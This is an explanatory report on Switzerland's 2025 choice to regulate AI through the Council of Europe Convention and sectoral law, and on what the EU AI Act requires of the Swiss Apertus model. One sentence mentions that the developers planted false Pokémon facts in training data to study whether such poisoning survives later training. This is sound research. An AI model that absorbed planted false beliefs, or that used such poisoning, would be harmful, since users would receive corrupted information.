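# Switzerland's 2025 decision on AI regulation and the Apertus language model

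## What Switzerland decided in February 2025, and why

On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member national government, decided to regulate artificial intelligence by ratifying an international treaty on AI and working the treaty's requirements into existing Swiss laws. It did not propose a general AI statute like the one the European Union had passed the year before. Switzerland had no legislation specifically about AI at the time.

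The decision has three parts, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page of the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM, or BAKOM in German), which did much of the preparatory work. Switzerland will incorporate the Council of Europe's AI Convention into its law. Where this requires new legislation, the changes will go into the law of each sector as far as possible, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. The government (the Federal Council) will also develop non-binding measures, such as agreements under which companies declare their own practices. In its press release, *AI regulation* (2025), it named healthcare and transport as sectors where work on AI rules would continue.

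The Convention's full name is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted it in May 2024. 57 countries had negotiated the text under a Swiss chair. It is the first binding treaty on AI. Governments that join must ensure that AI use respects human rights, democratic processes and the rule of law, but they have wide freedom in how they do this, especially with private companies.

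By contrast, the EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI mainly as a product. It sorts systems by risk and sets rules for each level, ranging from no duties to a ban. It also has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks. The Act does not bind Switzerland, but it applies to Swiss providers active in the EU market.

One such model is Apertus, a family of open language models released on 2 September 2025, seven months after the decision. The two federal universities of technology, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and trained it on CSCS's Alps supercomputer. The developers say Apertus respects Swiss law and the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act, although Switzerland had no AI statute of its own.

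### From the mandate to the overview report

The government had earlier seen less need to act. In 2019 a working group of federal departments reported that existing law was in principle sufficient for AI, though it found that some fields needed considerable clarification. In 2020 the Federal Council issued seven guidelines for its own administration and otherwise left AI to the offices in charge of each sector. Then generative AI spread, the Convention and the AI Act took shape, and members of parliament and campaigners called for clarity.

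On 22 November 2023 the Federal Council instructed the department that includes OFCOM, together with the foreign ministry, to set out by the end of 2024 the possible approaches to regulating AI. The mandate left the outcome open but required them to build on existing Swiss law and to look for approaches compatible with both the Convention and the AI Act.

The resulting overview report is available in English as OFCOM's *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025) and in German as BAKOM's *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025). Around 25 federal bodies worked on it, and companies, academics and civil society groups could present their views at meetings during 2024. The report covers only federal law, not cantonal or communal law, and leaves out education, infrastructure, security and sustainability.

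OFCOM assessed every approach against three aims, which the Federal Council then adopted: to strengthen Switzerland as a place for innovation, to protect fundamental rights "including economic freedom", and to increase public trust in AI. The second aim can conflict with itself, because it covers both the job applicant screened out by a biased system and the company that would have to pay to prevent this. On trust, OFCOM cited a 2024 survey in which people had rather little confidence that the state would regulate AI appropriately.

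### The options

OFCOM outlined three approaches, each building on the one before. The most modest was to continue regulating AI sector by sector. Each federal office would amend the laws in its own field when it saw a need, nobody would coordinate responses to shared problems, and Switzerland would stay out of the Convention. New duties might fall on an authority, on private firms or on both, depending on the sector. OFCOM expected this approach to give businesses the most freedom and to be the cheapest, since it needed no new institutions.

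But some problems span several sectors. If a bank, a hospital and a tax office all use AI to help make decisions about people, the sector-by-sector approach would leave three different offices to work out what each institution has to explain, and when. OFCOM expected contradictions and gaps, extra work for legislators, and a loss of public trust. It also warned that protection of fundamental rights might come too late or be inadequate.

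Ratifying the Convention would keep the sectoral work going and add a coordinated layer. OFCOM found that Swiss law would need changes above all in transparency, in the assessment of AI systems' risks and effects, and in supervision. Some cross-sector measures seemed necessary however lightly Switzerland implemented the treaty, and self-regulation alone would not be enough for the private sector. In return, Switzerland would match the international standard of protection, show its population that it took the risks seriously, and remain a dependable partner for trade in AI. The government would still have to choose between a minimal and a wider implementation, for which OFCOM gave examples:

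| | Minimal implementation | Wider implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Public register of AI systems | Systems that the state uses | Possibly private systems as well |
| Risk and impact assessment | Duty for public bodies and a limited circle of private ones, in less detail | Duty for more private bodies, in more detail, perhaps with an authority confirming the result |
| Discrimination | Some further measures, but no extension of existing guarantees | Possibly stronger protection against discrimination by private actors |
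| Supervision | Existing authorities with reduced powers, for example to investigate but not to impose sanctions | Bodies that could also take decisions or impose sanctions |
| Federal coordination | An existing office, or a network of them | Possibly a new office |

Even the minimal version would apply to some companies, where fundamental rights have an effect between private parties, directly or through private law. The revised Federal Act on Data Protection (FADP), in force since September 2023, already requires anyone who fully automates a decision about a person to tell that person. OFCOM suggested that the minimal version could extend this duty to partly automated decisions. That would matter a good deal in practice, since an employer who lets software rank applicants and then picks from the top of the list has not fully automated the decision. The wider version would protect fundamental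 rights more completely and put more requirements on business.

The most far-reaching approach was to ratify the Convention and implement it through a Swiss product law modelled on the AI Act. Companies and authorities that provide or use AI systems would have duties such as assessing risks, meeting data quality standards and keeping extensive documentation. The risk levels would have to match the EU's, and OFCOM thought a separate statute would make sense. The benefit would be easier access to the EU market, but only if Switzerland and the EU also extended their agreement on recognising each other's product tests.

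OFCOM also warned that firms selling only in Switzerland would have to meet EU standards, and that imports from countries with different rules could face new barriers. It considered the approaches too vague for a serious estimate of costs in Switzerland, so it gave none and cited the EU's 2021 impact assessment instead. That assessment estimated total compliance costs at 100 to 500 million euros by 2025, or up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI systems, with conformity assessments adding perhaps another 2–5%. Swiss companies already subject to the AI Act would probably have no additional costs.

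The Federal Council recognisably chose the ratification approach, and its wording leans towards the minimal version. It makes sectoral change the default and general rules the exception, and it relies partly on voluntary measures. But it did not settle how much would be required of private companies, which is the main difference between the two versions. Homburger's *Swiss AI Regulation* concluded that there would be no Swiss equivalent of the AI Act. *Schweizer KI-Regulierung nimmt Form an*, from another law firm, Wenger Vieli, pointed out that the chosen approach still leaves room for rules resembling the EU's risk-based model, possibly including bans. Both readings can be right, because Parliament can write strict, risk-based duties into existing laws without creating a single new AI law.

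### The evidence behind the choice

For the international part of its evidence, OFCOM compared AI regulation in 20 countries on six continents between spring and autumn 2024. OFCOM's *Analyse der Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz in verschiedenen Ländern und Weltregionen* (2024) examines what each country's rules contain and whether they are binding, whether they cover the private sector, whether they apply by sector or across all sectors, how far the legislation has progressed, and who enforces it. Staff worked mostly from public information, which Swiss embassies then checked.

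No approach clearly prevailed. The United Kingdom, Israel and China preferred sectoral rules, while Canada, Brazil, South Korea and the EU had chosen general ones. Australia, Japan, Singapore and the United States relied on voluntary guidelines for private companies. All 20 countries recognised a need to act, and most, unlike Switzerland, also had a national AI strategy or action plan.

OFCOM's comparison of countries helps counter the claim that Switzerland had to follow the EU because everyone else was doing so, but it does little more. Very few countries outside the EU had binding AI rules in force, so OFCOM was largely comparing plans and could not say which approach had worked better. It observed that other states were taking up the EU's risk-based model, but it based this on Canada and Brazil, where the rules were still bills.

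The domestic evidence supports the decision less well. From 11 to 28 March 2024, OFCOM surveyed 66 federal bodies about AI in their fields, and 41 replied. OFCOM's *Überblick zu aktuellen sektoriellen Regulierungsaktivitäten im Zusammenhang mit Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2024) reports that 80 per cent saw a need for AI regulation across sectors, on the grounds that the sectoral approach alone is insufficient. The only other possible answer was that the sectoral approach is enough.

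Respondents favoured a common approach because they expected that separate offices would not all regulate in time and that their rules would diverge. They also thought it would make better use of scarce staff and expertise, and they wanted compatibility with EU law. OFCOM softened the finding somewhat in its overview report. It wrote that a majority had called a purely sectoral approach insufficient and that an overarching approach did not seem far-fetched to 80%, although the questionnaire had no answer option worded that weakly.

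The figure calls for some caution. Eighty per cent of the 41 respondents is about 33 bodies, half the number OFCOM asked. Those that did not answer included the Federal Office of Transport, the Federal Social Insurance Office, the cybersecurity office and the federal anti-racism unit, all of which might be expected to have a view. OFCOM also let each respondent define AI for itself. Still, these offices would have to make a sectoral approach work, and most of those that answered doubted that it could work on its own.

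The survey respondents rejected a purely sectoral approach, and the government did too by ratifying the Convention, so the Federal Council did not necessarily overrule its own administration. The respondents also didn't ask for a Swiss AI Act. They wanted common answers to common problems, with sectoral questions left to the sectors. The difference between the two positions is one of emphasis, though it may be large. Most respondents saw problems such as opaque decisions, weak data protection and discrimination in many fields and wanted a shared solution, while the Federal Council decided to use shared solutions sparingly. Whether that answers the survey depends on how much the coming legislation treats as "central" to fundamental rights, with transparency as the obvious test.

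### First reactions

The business federation economiesuisse welcomed the decision the same day. In its *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* (2025), Angela Anthamatten and Lukas Federer argued that many Swiss laws already cover AI. They wanted lawmakers to wait for concrete gaps and failures and address them precisely, sector by sector, rather than restrict the technology in advance to prevent every conceivable problem. They argued that rules that are too strict or too detailed slow innovation and put a country at a disadvantage against less strict competitors, and they gave the AI Act as the prime example. They still wanted Swiss rules to be compatible with EU law, to avoid new trade barriers, but saw the Act as a source of ideas and not as a template.

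Economiesuisse's strongest point is about existing law. The government's lawyers agreed with it in the legal analysis that OFCOM published with the overview report. They found that Swiss law applies to AI in full, and that moving towards the AI Act would take extensive legislation. But economiesuisse quoted OFCOM selectively. It cited OFCOM's sentence that technology-neutral Swiss law offers a stable foundation for AI. In the next sentence, OFCOM wrote that adjustments were already necessary and that the current framework looked unable to meet the three aims satisfactorily. OFCOM also thought easier market access would require Swiss duties equivalent to the AI Act's in central respects. The federation did not speak for all Swiss business, as OFCOM had found no single position among companies. OFCOM had also found no reliable figures on the size of the Swiss AI market.

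The left complained that the government had not gone far enough. In a column titled *Mehr Mut bei der Regulation von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), the Zurich party Alternative Liste called the decision a step in the right direction but too hesitant and short-sighted. The party read the emphasis on economic potential as an invitation to business to request the regulation it wanted, with the risks to be dealt with later, case by case. It wanted transparency about training data, accountability for platforms and AI providers that accept harm for profit, and sustainability along the whole supply chain. It wanted these measures in the cantons and communes too, and well before 2028, when it expected the new rules. OFCOM had excluded some of these matters from its report from the start. The party also called for an open "AI economy" in public and cooperative hands, as a counterweight to the global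 technology companies. Apertus could be described in similar terms.

Before the decision, AlgorithmWatch CH, an advocacy group that studies the social effects of algorithms, had called for rules that protect fundamental rights, defend democracy and make sustainability possible (Pannatier and Müller, 2024, *Rahmenbedingungen für Algorithmen & Künstliche Intelligenz*). While states were still negotiating the Convention, Müller and Pannatier had also warned that governments might be able to limit it to public authorities and largely exclude private companies. The minimal implementation moves in that direction, though it would not go as far.

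OFCOM acknowledged that Swiss law has only fragmentary rules against discrimination by private actors. *Schutz vor algorithmischer Diskriminierung*, by the Federal Commission against Racism (EKR), called for a general anti-discrimination law that would bind both authorities and private actors. People would only have to make discrimination plausible, and the defendant would then have to disprove it. Specialised organisations could also bring claims. The jurist Binder, who worked with Florent Thouvenin of the University of Zurich to draft a legal opinion behind such proposals, told Swissinfo that current law makes it virtually impossible to identify discrimination by AI case by case. The pattern becomes visible only when a system has affected many people.

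If Binder is right, this is a serious problem for economiesuisse's method. A legislator who waits for concrete failures before acting needs a way to detect them, and a rejected applicant who knows only her own result cannot provide one. Registers, impact assessments and supervisors with real powers could reveal at least some failures. The minimal and wider implementations differ most on these measures, and the Federal Council had not yet committed itself on them.

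## How the Council of Europe Convention becomes Swiss law

The Convention puts duties on states, and nobody can rely on it directly in a Swiss court. Parliament first has to write the Convention's requirements into Swiss law. The Federal Office of Justice's legal analysis for the overview report, *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024), gives the most detailed account of how much would have to change. The office finished it in August 2024, before the government had chosen an approach, and described it as only a first step. The government has not yet published a draft law, so the analysis is still the best guide to what the Convention would mean in Switzerland.

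### What the Convention requires

The general duty to protect human rights, democratic processes and the rule of law covers an AI system's life cycle from planning and data collection through use to shutdown. Biased training data can therefore be a problem under the Convention before anyone has used the system.

The Convention adds seven principles. The CADE Project's *Switzerland signs Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists them as human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality and non-discrimination, privacy and data protection, reliability, and safe innovation. The principles are broad, and the state decides which measures suit each system. Transparency, for example, can mean publishing a system's purpose and known limits, explaining its results, or labelling the text and images it generates.

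Other obligations are more concrete. People whose rights an AI system has violated must have an accessible and effective way to complain, and enough information to use it. The state must set up a framework for assessing and reducing the risks and effects of AI systems. It must also examine whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, though it does not have to ban anything. Finally, it must name at least one supervisory body that is functionally independent of government and parliament and has the powers, expertise and resources it needs.

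Switzerland will face little outside pressure to do all this well. Each member state reports on its measures to a conference of all the members, within two years of joining and regularly after that. The conference can make only non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the convention.

### Public bodies, companies and the exemptions

Each state must apply the Convention to its own authorities and to private firms that act on their behalf. During the negotiations, states disagreed over whether it should also cover other private actors. As a compromise, Article 3 requires each state to address the risks of AI used by these actors, either by applying the Convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking other measures. The state declares its choice to the Council of Europe's Secretary General when it ratifies, and can change it at any time.

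In principle, the other measures could be administrative guidance or voluntary commitments. The Bundesamt für Justiz doubted that either would be enough in Switzerland. Rules that impose duties on companies affect their economic freedom, so they generally need a statute. The office therefore assumed that lawmakers would extend the Convention's provisions to the private sector, but would treat companies differently from the state when Swiss law gives a reason to.

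The Convention would still affect companies only where fundamental rights apply between private parties. These rights usually apply that way only through ordinary legislation, and the only one the constitution applies directly is equal pay for women and men. One of the office's examples of what could fall outside the Convention is a robot mower that cuts only half the garden. The owner may have a warranty claim but is unlikely to have a human rights complaint. A hiring tool that ranks women lower would presumably be covered, since the Gender Equality Act already applies to private employers.

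National defence is outside the Convention because the Council of Europe has no competence for it, but other international law still applies. States may also exempt activities that protect their national security, though not ordinary police work. Swiss negotiators had wanted the Convention to cover national security fully, and the office assumes in its analysis that the Convention would apply even to the Federal Intelligence Service. If the draft law keeps to that assumption, Switzerland will go further than the Convention requires.

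Research and development is exempt from the convention until the developers make the system available for use. The exemption does not cover tests that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The duties in Article 13, on safe innovation, and Article 25(2), on the exchange of information between states, apply to research in any case. Once developers release a system, it should in principle comply, and so should its design and development. The exemption would therefore be of little use to the developers of a released model such as Apertus.

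### Where Swiss law falls short

The Bundesamt für Justiz went through the Convention article by article and sorted the results into three groups.

Swiss law already appears to meet some of the convention's articles. The office cites Article 5, on democratic processes and the rule of law, and Article 19, on public consultation about important AI questions, which Switzerland already practises. For Article 5, it pointed to voting law, among other things. Citizens can challenge a federal vote over irregularities and have to prove only that these could have changed the result. But the courts are very reluctant to annul votes, and the office conceded that these rules can't prevent violations because they take effect only afterwards. Swiss law still appears to meet Article 5 partly because the article requires no particular measure.

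For a second group of articles, Swiss law has relevant rules that do not go far enough:

- **Article 8 (transparency and oversight).** Data protection law requires some disclosure, and anyone can request documents from federal authorities. The office found this insufficient, at least for the public sector. It suggested a public register of the AI systems that authorities use, detailed documentation, and regular audits and tests. Swiss law also has no general duty to label AI-generated content.
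- **Article 13 (safe innovation).** Several Swiss laws allow pilot projects, and more than ten have tested automated driving. What is largely missing is a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which companies can try out a system under real or simulated conditions. The canton of Zurich has run something similar since 2022.
- **Article 14 (remedies).** People can already complain and sue, and the Convention doesn't ask for new kinds of legal action. The weakness is that they may not learn enough about a system to make use of their rights.
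- **Article 15 (procedural safeguards).** The right to be heard already applies when an authority uses AI. The office wanted a closer look at how authorities would guarantee it in automated procedures.

Articles 16 and 26 have no general Swiss counterpart. Article 16 requires a framework for assessing risks and impacts. The closest Swiss equivalent is the impact assessment under the FADP, which concerns personal data. Article 26 requires effective supervision. Switzerland has several independent supervisors, including the data protection commissioner, but none has a remit that covers the whole Convention. Parliament would have to extend existing mandates or create a new authority and define its powers.

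The gaps in this last group look like the hardest to close, and official descriptions of what they require differ. In its summary of the legal analysis, the Bundesamt für Justiz wrote that lawmakers could consider new measures. In the overview report, BAKOM wrote that new legal bases would be necessary. BAKOM's wording fits better with the Bundesamt für Justiz's own detailed finding that Article 26 requires lawmakers to act.

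### One decision under both sets of rules

According to Netzwoche's *Wie KI die Bundesverwaltung effizienter machen soll* (2026), the Federal Council wants to automate more of the administration's work in the coming years, including the review of cases. This could make it more common for a federal office to stop a benefit that someone lives on because software has flagged their file as suspicious.

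If the software makes the decision alone, the woman has fairly good rights today. Under Article 21 of the FADP, the office must tell her that the decision was automated. She can, in principle, give her side and demand that a person review it. She can also ask for the logic behind the decision, meaning the algorithm's basic assumptions, not its code.

If a caseworker reads the software's recommendation, agrees and signs, the FADP's rules on automated decisions do not apply, even if the caseworker has agreed with the software every time for a year. The woman keeps her constitutional right to a reasoned decision and to see her file. But the reasons may be the caseworker's summary of the facts, and the specific duty to tell her about an automated decision no longer applies.

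Article 14 of the Convention closes much of this gap. It also covers decisions that rest substantially on an AI system, regardless of who signs them. The woman would have to receive enough information to contest the decision and, where appropriate, the use of the system itself. She might argue, for instance, that the office had no legal basis for using it. According to the Bundesamt für Justiz, the explanation should give the logic behind the decision in her particular case, and a general description of how the system works would not be enough.

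Article 14 applies only to systems that can significantly affect human rights, and Parliament will decide what counts as significant. Trade secrets and other people's data can restrict what the affected person learns. The software's developer, rather than the authority, will usually hold the relevant information. With machine learning, even the developer may struggle to explain a single result.

If a bank had turned down her loan application in the same way, she would have weaker legal grounds to challenge it. The constitutional right to a reasoned decision binds authorities, not banks, and the Convention would help only where a fundamental right has effect between private parties. EU law goes further. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The Bundesamt für Justiz wanted to monitor what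 that judgment would mean for Switzerland. OFCOM's suggested extension to partly automated decisions would cover both the bank and the federal office, which makes it perhaps the most useful single change under consideration.

### From signature to ratification

Federal Councillor Albert Rösti, who heads the department that includes OFCOM, signed the Convention in Strasbourg on 27 March 2025. A signature does not bind Switzerland to the Convention's obligations. The justice department is now writing the draft law with Rösti's department and the foreign ministry. According to OFCOM, it will contain rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. These topics match most of the gaps identified in the legal analysis. Remedies and sandboxes are not on the list, although rules on transparency or data protection could cover part of what Article 14 requires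 on remedies.

The next step is the consultation, which OFCOM now expects in spring 2027. The government first planned to have the draft ready by the end of 2026, according to Burkhalter's *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI* (2026), an article from the Bern University of Applied Sciences, and the CADE Project expected the consultation to begin by then. A delay of a few months is short by Swiss standards, but most of the work comes after the consultation. Consultations normally last at least three months. The Federal Council then evaluates the replies, revises the draft and sends it to Parliament, where both chambers must approve the treaty and the changes to the law. Switzerland elects a new parliament in October 2027, which will probably be the one to debate the bill.

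Because the treaty requires changes to federal statutes, citizens can demand a popular vote on it by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days. Parliament may combine the treaty and the legal changes in one package, in which case a single vote would decide both. The Federal Council can ratify the treaty only after these steps. The Alternative Liste expected new rules in 2028, which now looks optimistic.

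The Convention enters into force internationally about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The EU and nine states, including the United Kingdom and the United States, signed it on the opening day, 5 September 2024, but signatures do not count towards the five. Switzerland cannot ratify the Convention until Parliament has finished dealing with it, and ratifications by other countries create no duties for Switzerland in the meantime.

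### The voluntary measures

Alongside the draft law, OFCOM is coordinating the non-binding measures, which can include industry standards or guidelines. The main argument for these measures is speed, because legislation usually takes several years. The Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026) reports that participants at a meeting on 10 February 2026 discussed ideas for self-regulation from the media and energy industries, and broadly welcomed starting with measures that could begin sooner than legislation.

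The first results came on 28 October 2026, when the Federal Council took note of two OFCOM documents, as Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) reported. One is a report, based on a survey of all federal agencies, that outlines current and planned measures in sectors such as transport, energy, health and media. The other is a guide to writing an AI code of conduct. Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026) describes it as a toolbox for associations and companies. It offers ready-made passages at three levels of detail and suggests a process for agreeing on a text.

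Other recent Swiss projects give a better idea of what sector-specific measures can involve, and some of them are anything but voluntary:

- **Online platforms.** After the consultation on a planned law for large platforms, the Federal Council added AI platforms to it and expanded the protection of minors, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat will mehr Jugendschutz in geplanter Plattformregulierung* (2023), an article that the outlet has since updated.
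- **Media.** The government had proposed that large online services pay for journalistic content. Both chambers sent the bill back so that it would take AI into account, as Netzwoche's *Parlament will KI-Anbieter in die Pflicht nehmen* (2025) reports. In the earlier consultation, most participants had opposed regulating AI in that bill.
- **Federal administration.** The Federal Council adopted guidelines for using AI to automate administrative processes, according to Inside IT's *Bund beschleunigt Verwaltungsprozesse mit KI* (2026).

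Sector-specific regulation need not be light. On the media bill, for example, Parliament asked for more than the government had offered.

The code of conduct is harder to reconcile with the Convention, because OFCOM had found that self-regulation alone would probably not be enough for the private sector. Even with OFCOM's guide, a company can decline to adopt a code or adopt the shortest version, and a customer treated unfairly by its software gains no right to an explanation and no independent authority to turn to.

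The Bundesamt für Justiz thought that the necessary state measures might include supporting self-regulation, or obliging companies to set it up. OFCOM's guide is state support of a sort, but a template is about the weakest form, and the Bundesamt went on to assume that legislation would cover the private sector. The guide makes sense as a stopgap until there is a law, and as practical help afterwards. It would become a problem if the government cited it, in the declaration it must make on ratifying the convention, as a reason to ask less of companies.

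### The political dispute of 2026

While the lawyers worked on the draft, politicians argued about international rules for AI and what the government should try to achieve at the international AI summit that Switzerland will host in Geneva in June 2027. In July 2026, Rösti said that international governance of AI was a good thing if it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). By early October, members from every parliamentary group in the National Council, the larger chamber of Parliament, were calling for stricter regulation and wanted the summit to focus on global AI risks, according to Schurter's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (2026).

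The Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 co-signatories made a similar demand in a motion that would instruct the Federal Council to use the summit to start work on a binding international agreement, as ambitious as possible, to control severe risks from especially capable AI. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported that the Federal Council rejected the motion in November, although it shared some of the concern.

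Ratifying the Convention would not give the motion's supporters what they want. The Convention covers harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it excludes defence and contains no specific controls on the most capable models. The government can therefore consistently support the Convention and oppose the motion. Still, the motion's support from every parliamentary group suggests that Parliament may not fully accept Rösti's preference for minimal rules, either on this motion or in the draft law. The government's rejection is only a recommendation, and both chambers could still adopt the motion, though they would have to act quickly for it to make a difference in June.

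## What the EU AI Act requires of a Swiss model

While Switzerland drafts its own rules, Swiss companies and universities that supply AI to the EU already have to follow the EU AI Act. The Act defines a provider as a person or organization that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

### How the Act applies outside the EU

Swiss providers usually come under the Act by placing an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market. The Act can also apply when they sell nothing there, if someone in the EU uses a system's output. For example, a recruitment firm in Zurich might use software to rank job applicants and then send the shortlist to an employer in Munich. Even if the software runs only in Switzerland, the firm has duties under the Act because the employer uses the output in the EU. BAKOM explained that this rule stops companies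 from avoiding the Act by developing systems abroad and using the results in the EU.

The output rule covers AI systems, meaning finished applications. Apertus is a model, which someone has to build into an application before the public can use it. Its developers' obligations under the Act therefore depend on whether they placed it on the EU market by uploading it to Hugging Face, a repository where anyone can download it for free.

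The universities almost certainly placed Apertus on the EU market. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for general-purpose models lists downloads among the ways of placing a model on the market, alongside cloud services and integration into applications. The universities could object that publishing research results is not a commercial activity, but the Act expressly covers free supply, and their licence lets companies build products on the model.

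The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), from the law firm Freshfields, points out that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A provider that disagrees with them risks having to argue its case in court.

The Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide for developers, mentions full or partial exemptions for models developed for research or released as open source. EPFL and ETH Zurich could point to plenty of research in Apertus. For example, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the model's technical report, explains that the team planted false facts about Pokémon in the training data to study whether such manipulation survives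 later training.

The research exemption very probably does not cover the models, because it requires research to be their "sole" purpose. The same report presents them as suitable for a broad range of development uses, and their permissive licence lets companies use them commercially. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but that exemption ends with the release, much as it does under the Convention.

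A licence restricted to research would have given the developers a stronger case for the Act's research exemption. It would also have disqualified Apertus from the separate exemption for open-source models, which requires a licence that lets others use, modify and distribute the model. Apertus has a much better claim to the open-source exemption, although it covers less than the research exemption.

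### The duties of model providers

The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Both Apertus models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), exceed that threshold.

Article 53 of the Act requires providers of such models to prepare two sets of documents. The first is technical documentation that they must give on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. It covers the model's architecture, training process and data, and the computing power and energy used. The second is for developers who build applications on the model. Providers must supply it without being asked, and it must explain what the model is for, how to integrate it and where its training data came from.

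The provider also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law. That law generally allows text and data mining of works that the miner can lawfully access, unless the rightholder has opted out. The policy must therefore include ways to find and respect opt-outs, such as the robots.txt files that website owners use to tell automated collectors to stay away.

According to one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, the copyright duty applies wherever the training took place. The developers trained Apertus in Switzerland, where lawyers still disagree, according to BAKOM, about whether AI training is relevant to copyright at all. Even if Swiss law turned out to be more permissive than EU law, a Swiss provider would still have this duty under the recital. But recitals are not binding on their own, so a provider could contest the point.

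Article 53 also requires a sufficiently detailed public summary of the content used for training. Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing the model on the market. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice or by explaining to the Commission why their own methods are adequate.

Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties:

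| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for downstream developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
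| Extra safety and security duties | No | No | Yes |

To qualify, the provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence and may not charge for it. It must also publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. The two remaining duties both concern training data because, although anyone can inspect a published model, its parameters reveal little about which texts the developers used or whether they respected copyright.

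Apertus appears to meet the conditions, so EU law requires its developers to provide only a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. They can choose whether to publish anything else about the model, as long as Apertus stays below the threshold for systemic risk.

### The compute threshold

Under the Act, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are simple calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

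A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter for every token, a word or piece of a word. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, come from running the text through the model. The other four come from working backwards to calculate how each parameter should change. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, and the developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

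6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴

The rule-of-thumb estimate is 63% of the threshold. The developers, Hernández-Cano and colleagues, estimate 6.74 × 10²⁴, or about 67%. Their figure is higher mainly because they also counted the computation for the attention mechanism, which relates the tokens in a text to one another. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the rule of thumb gives 7.2 × 10²³.

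Both figures for the larger model cover only pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns from raw text. The Act also counts computing power used to improve the model between pretraining and release, such as for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. To reach the threshold, this later work would have needed almost half as much computing power as pretraining. Fine-tuning normally takes a small fraction of that, so Apertus is very likely below the threshold.

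A successor to Apertus could cross the threshold fairly easily. By the rule of thumb, it would do so if it were the same size but trained on 24 trillion tokens, or if it had 112 billion parameters and were trained on the same amount of text. The developers would then have to notify the Commission within two weeks. They could argue that the model was not among the most advanced, but if the Commission disagreed, they would lose the open-source exemption.

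They would also have to test the model against deliberate attacks, assess and reduce its risks to the EU as a whole, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The cybersecurity duty fits an open model badly, because one of its purposes is to prevent theft and anyone can already download an open model for free.

The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It is unlikely to designate Apertus, which is far behind the leading commercial models. Apertus's developers compare it mainly with other open models.

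The compute figure also matters to anyone who adapts Apertus. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the larger Apertus model, a third is about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. A hospital that fine-tunes Apertus on its own reports would use far less compute than that.

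### Dates and enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Apertus came out a month later, so its developers had to comply from the day of release. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Commission could not enforce these duties during the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it can demand documents, evaluate models and order providers to make changes or even withdraw a model, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Companies that build on a model can also complain to the AI Office about the provider's documentation or copyright policy.

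Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The higher amount is the limit, so even a provider that earns nothing from its model could be fined up to 15 million euros. Such a fine would probably be difficult to collect from a Swiss public university with no representative in the EU, and withdrawing the model would not delete copies people had already downloaded. The more realistic pressure would come from users, since European companies would hesitate to build on a model that the Commission had found to break the rules.

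The EU's July 2026 amendment to the Act did not change the dates for the duties on general-purpose models, which are in Chapter V. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the amendment, in force since 27 July, delays most duties for high-risk systems. The delay covers only Chapter III. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, now have until 2 December 2027, and high-risk AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028.

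Anyone who turns Apertus into a chatbot for people in the EU has further duties as the provider of an AI system. They must tell users that they are dealing with an AI and add a machine-readable mark to the generated text. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to add the mark.

### Products and the mutual recognition agreement

Switzerland's decision not to copy the EU AI Act does not change what the Act requires of Apertus, but it could make exporting more expensive for manufacturers.

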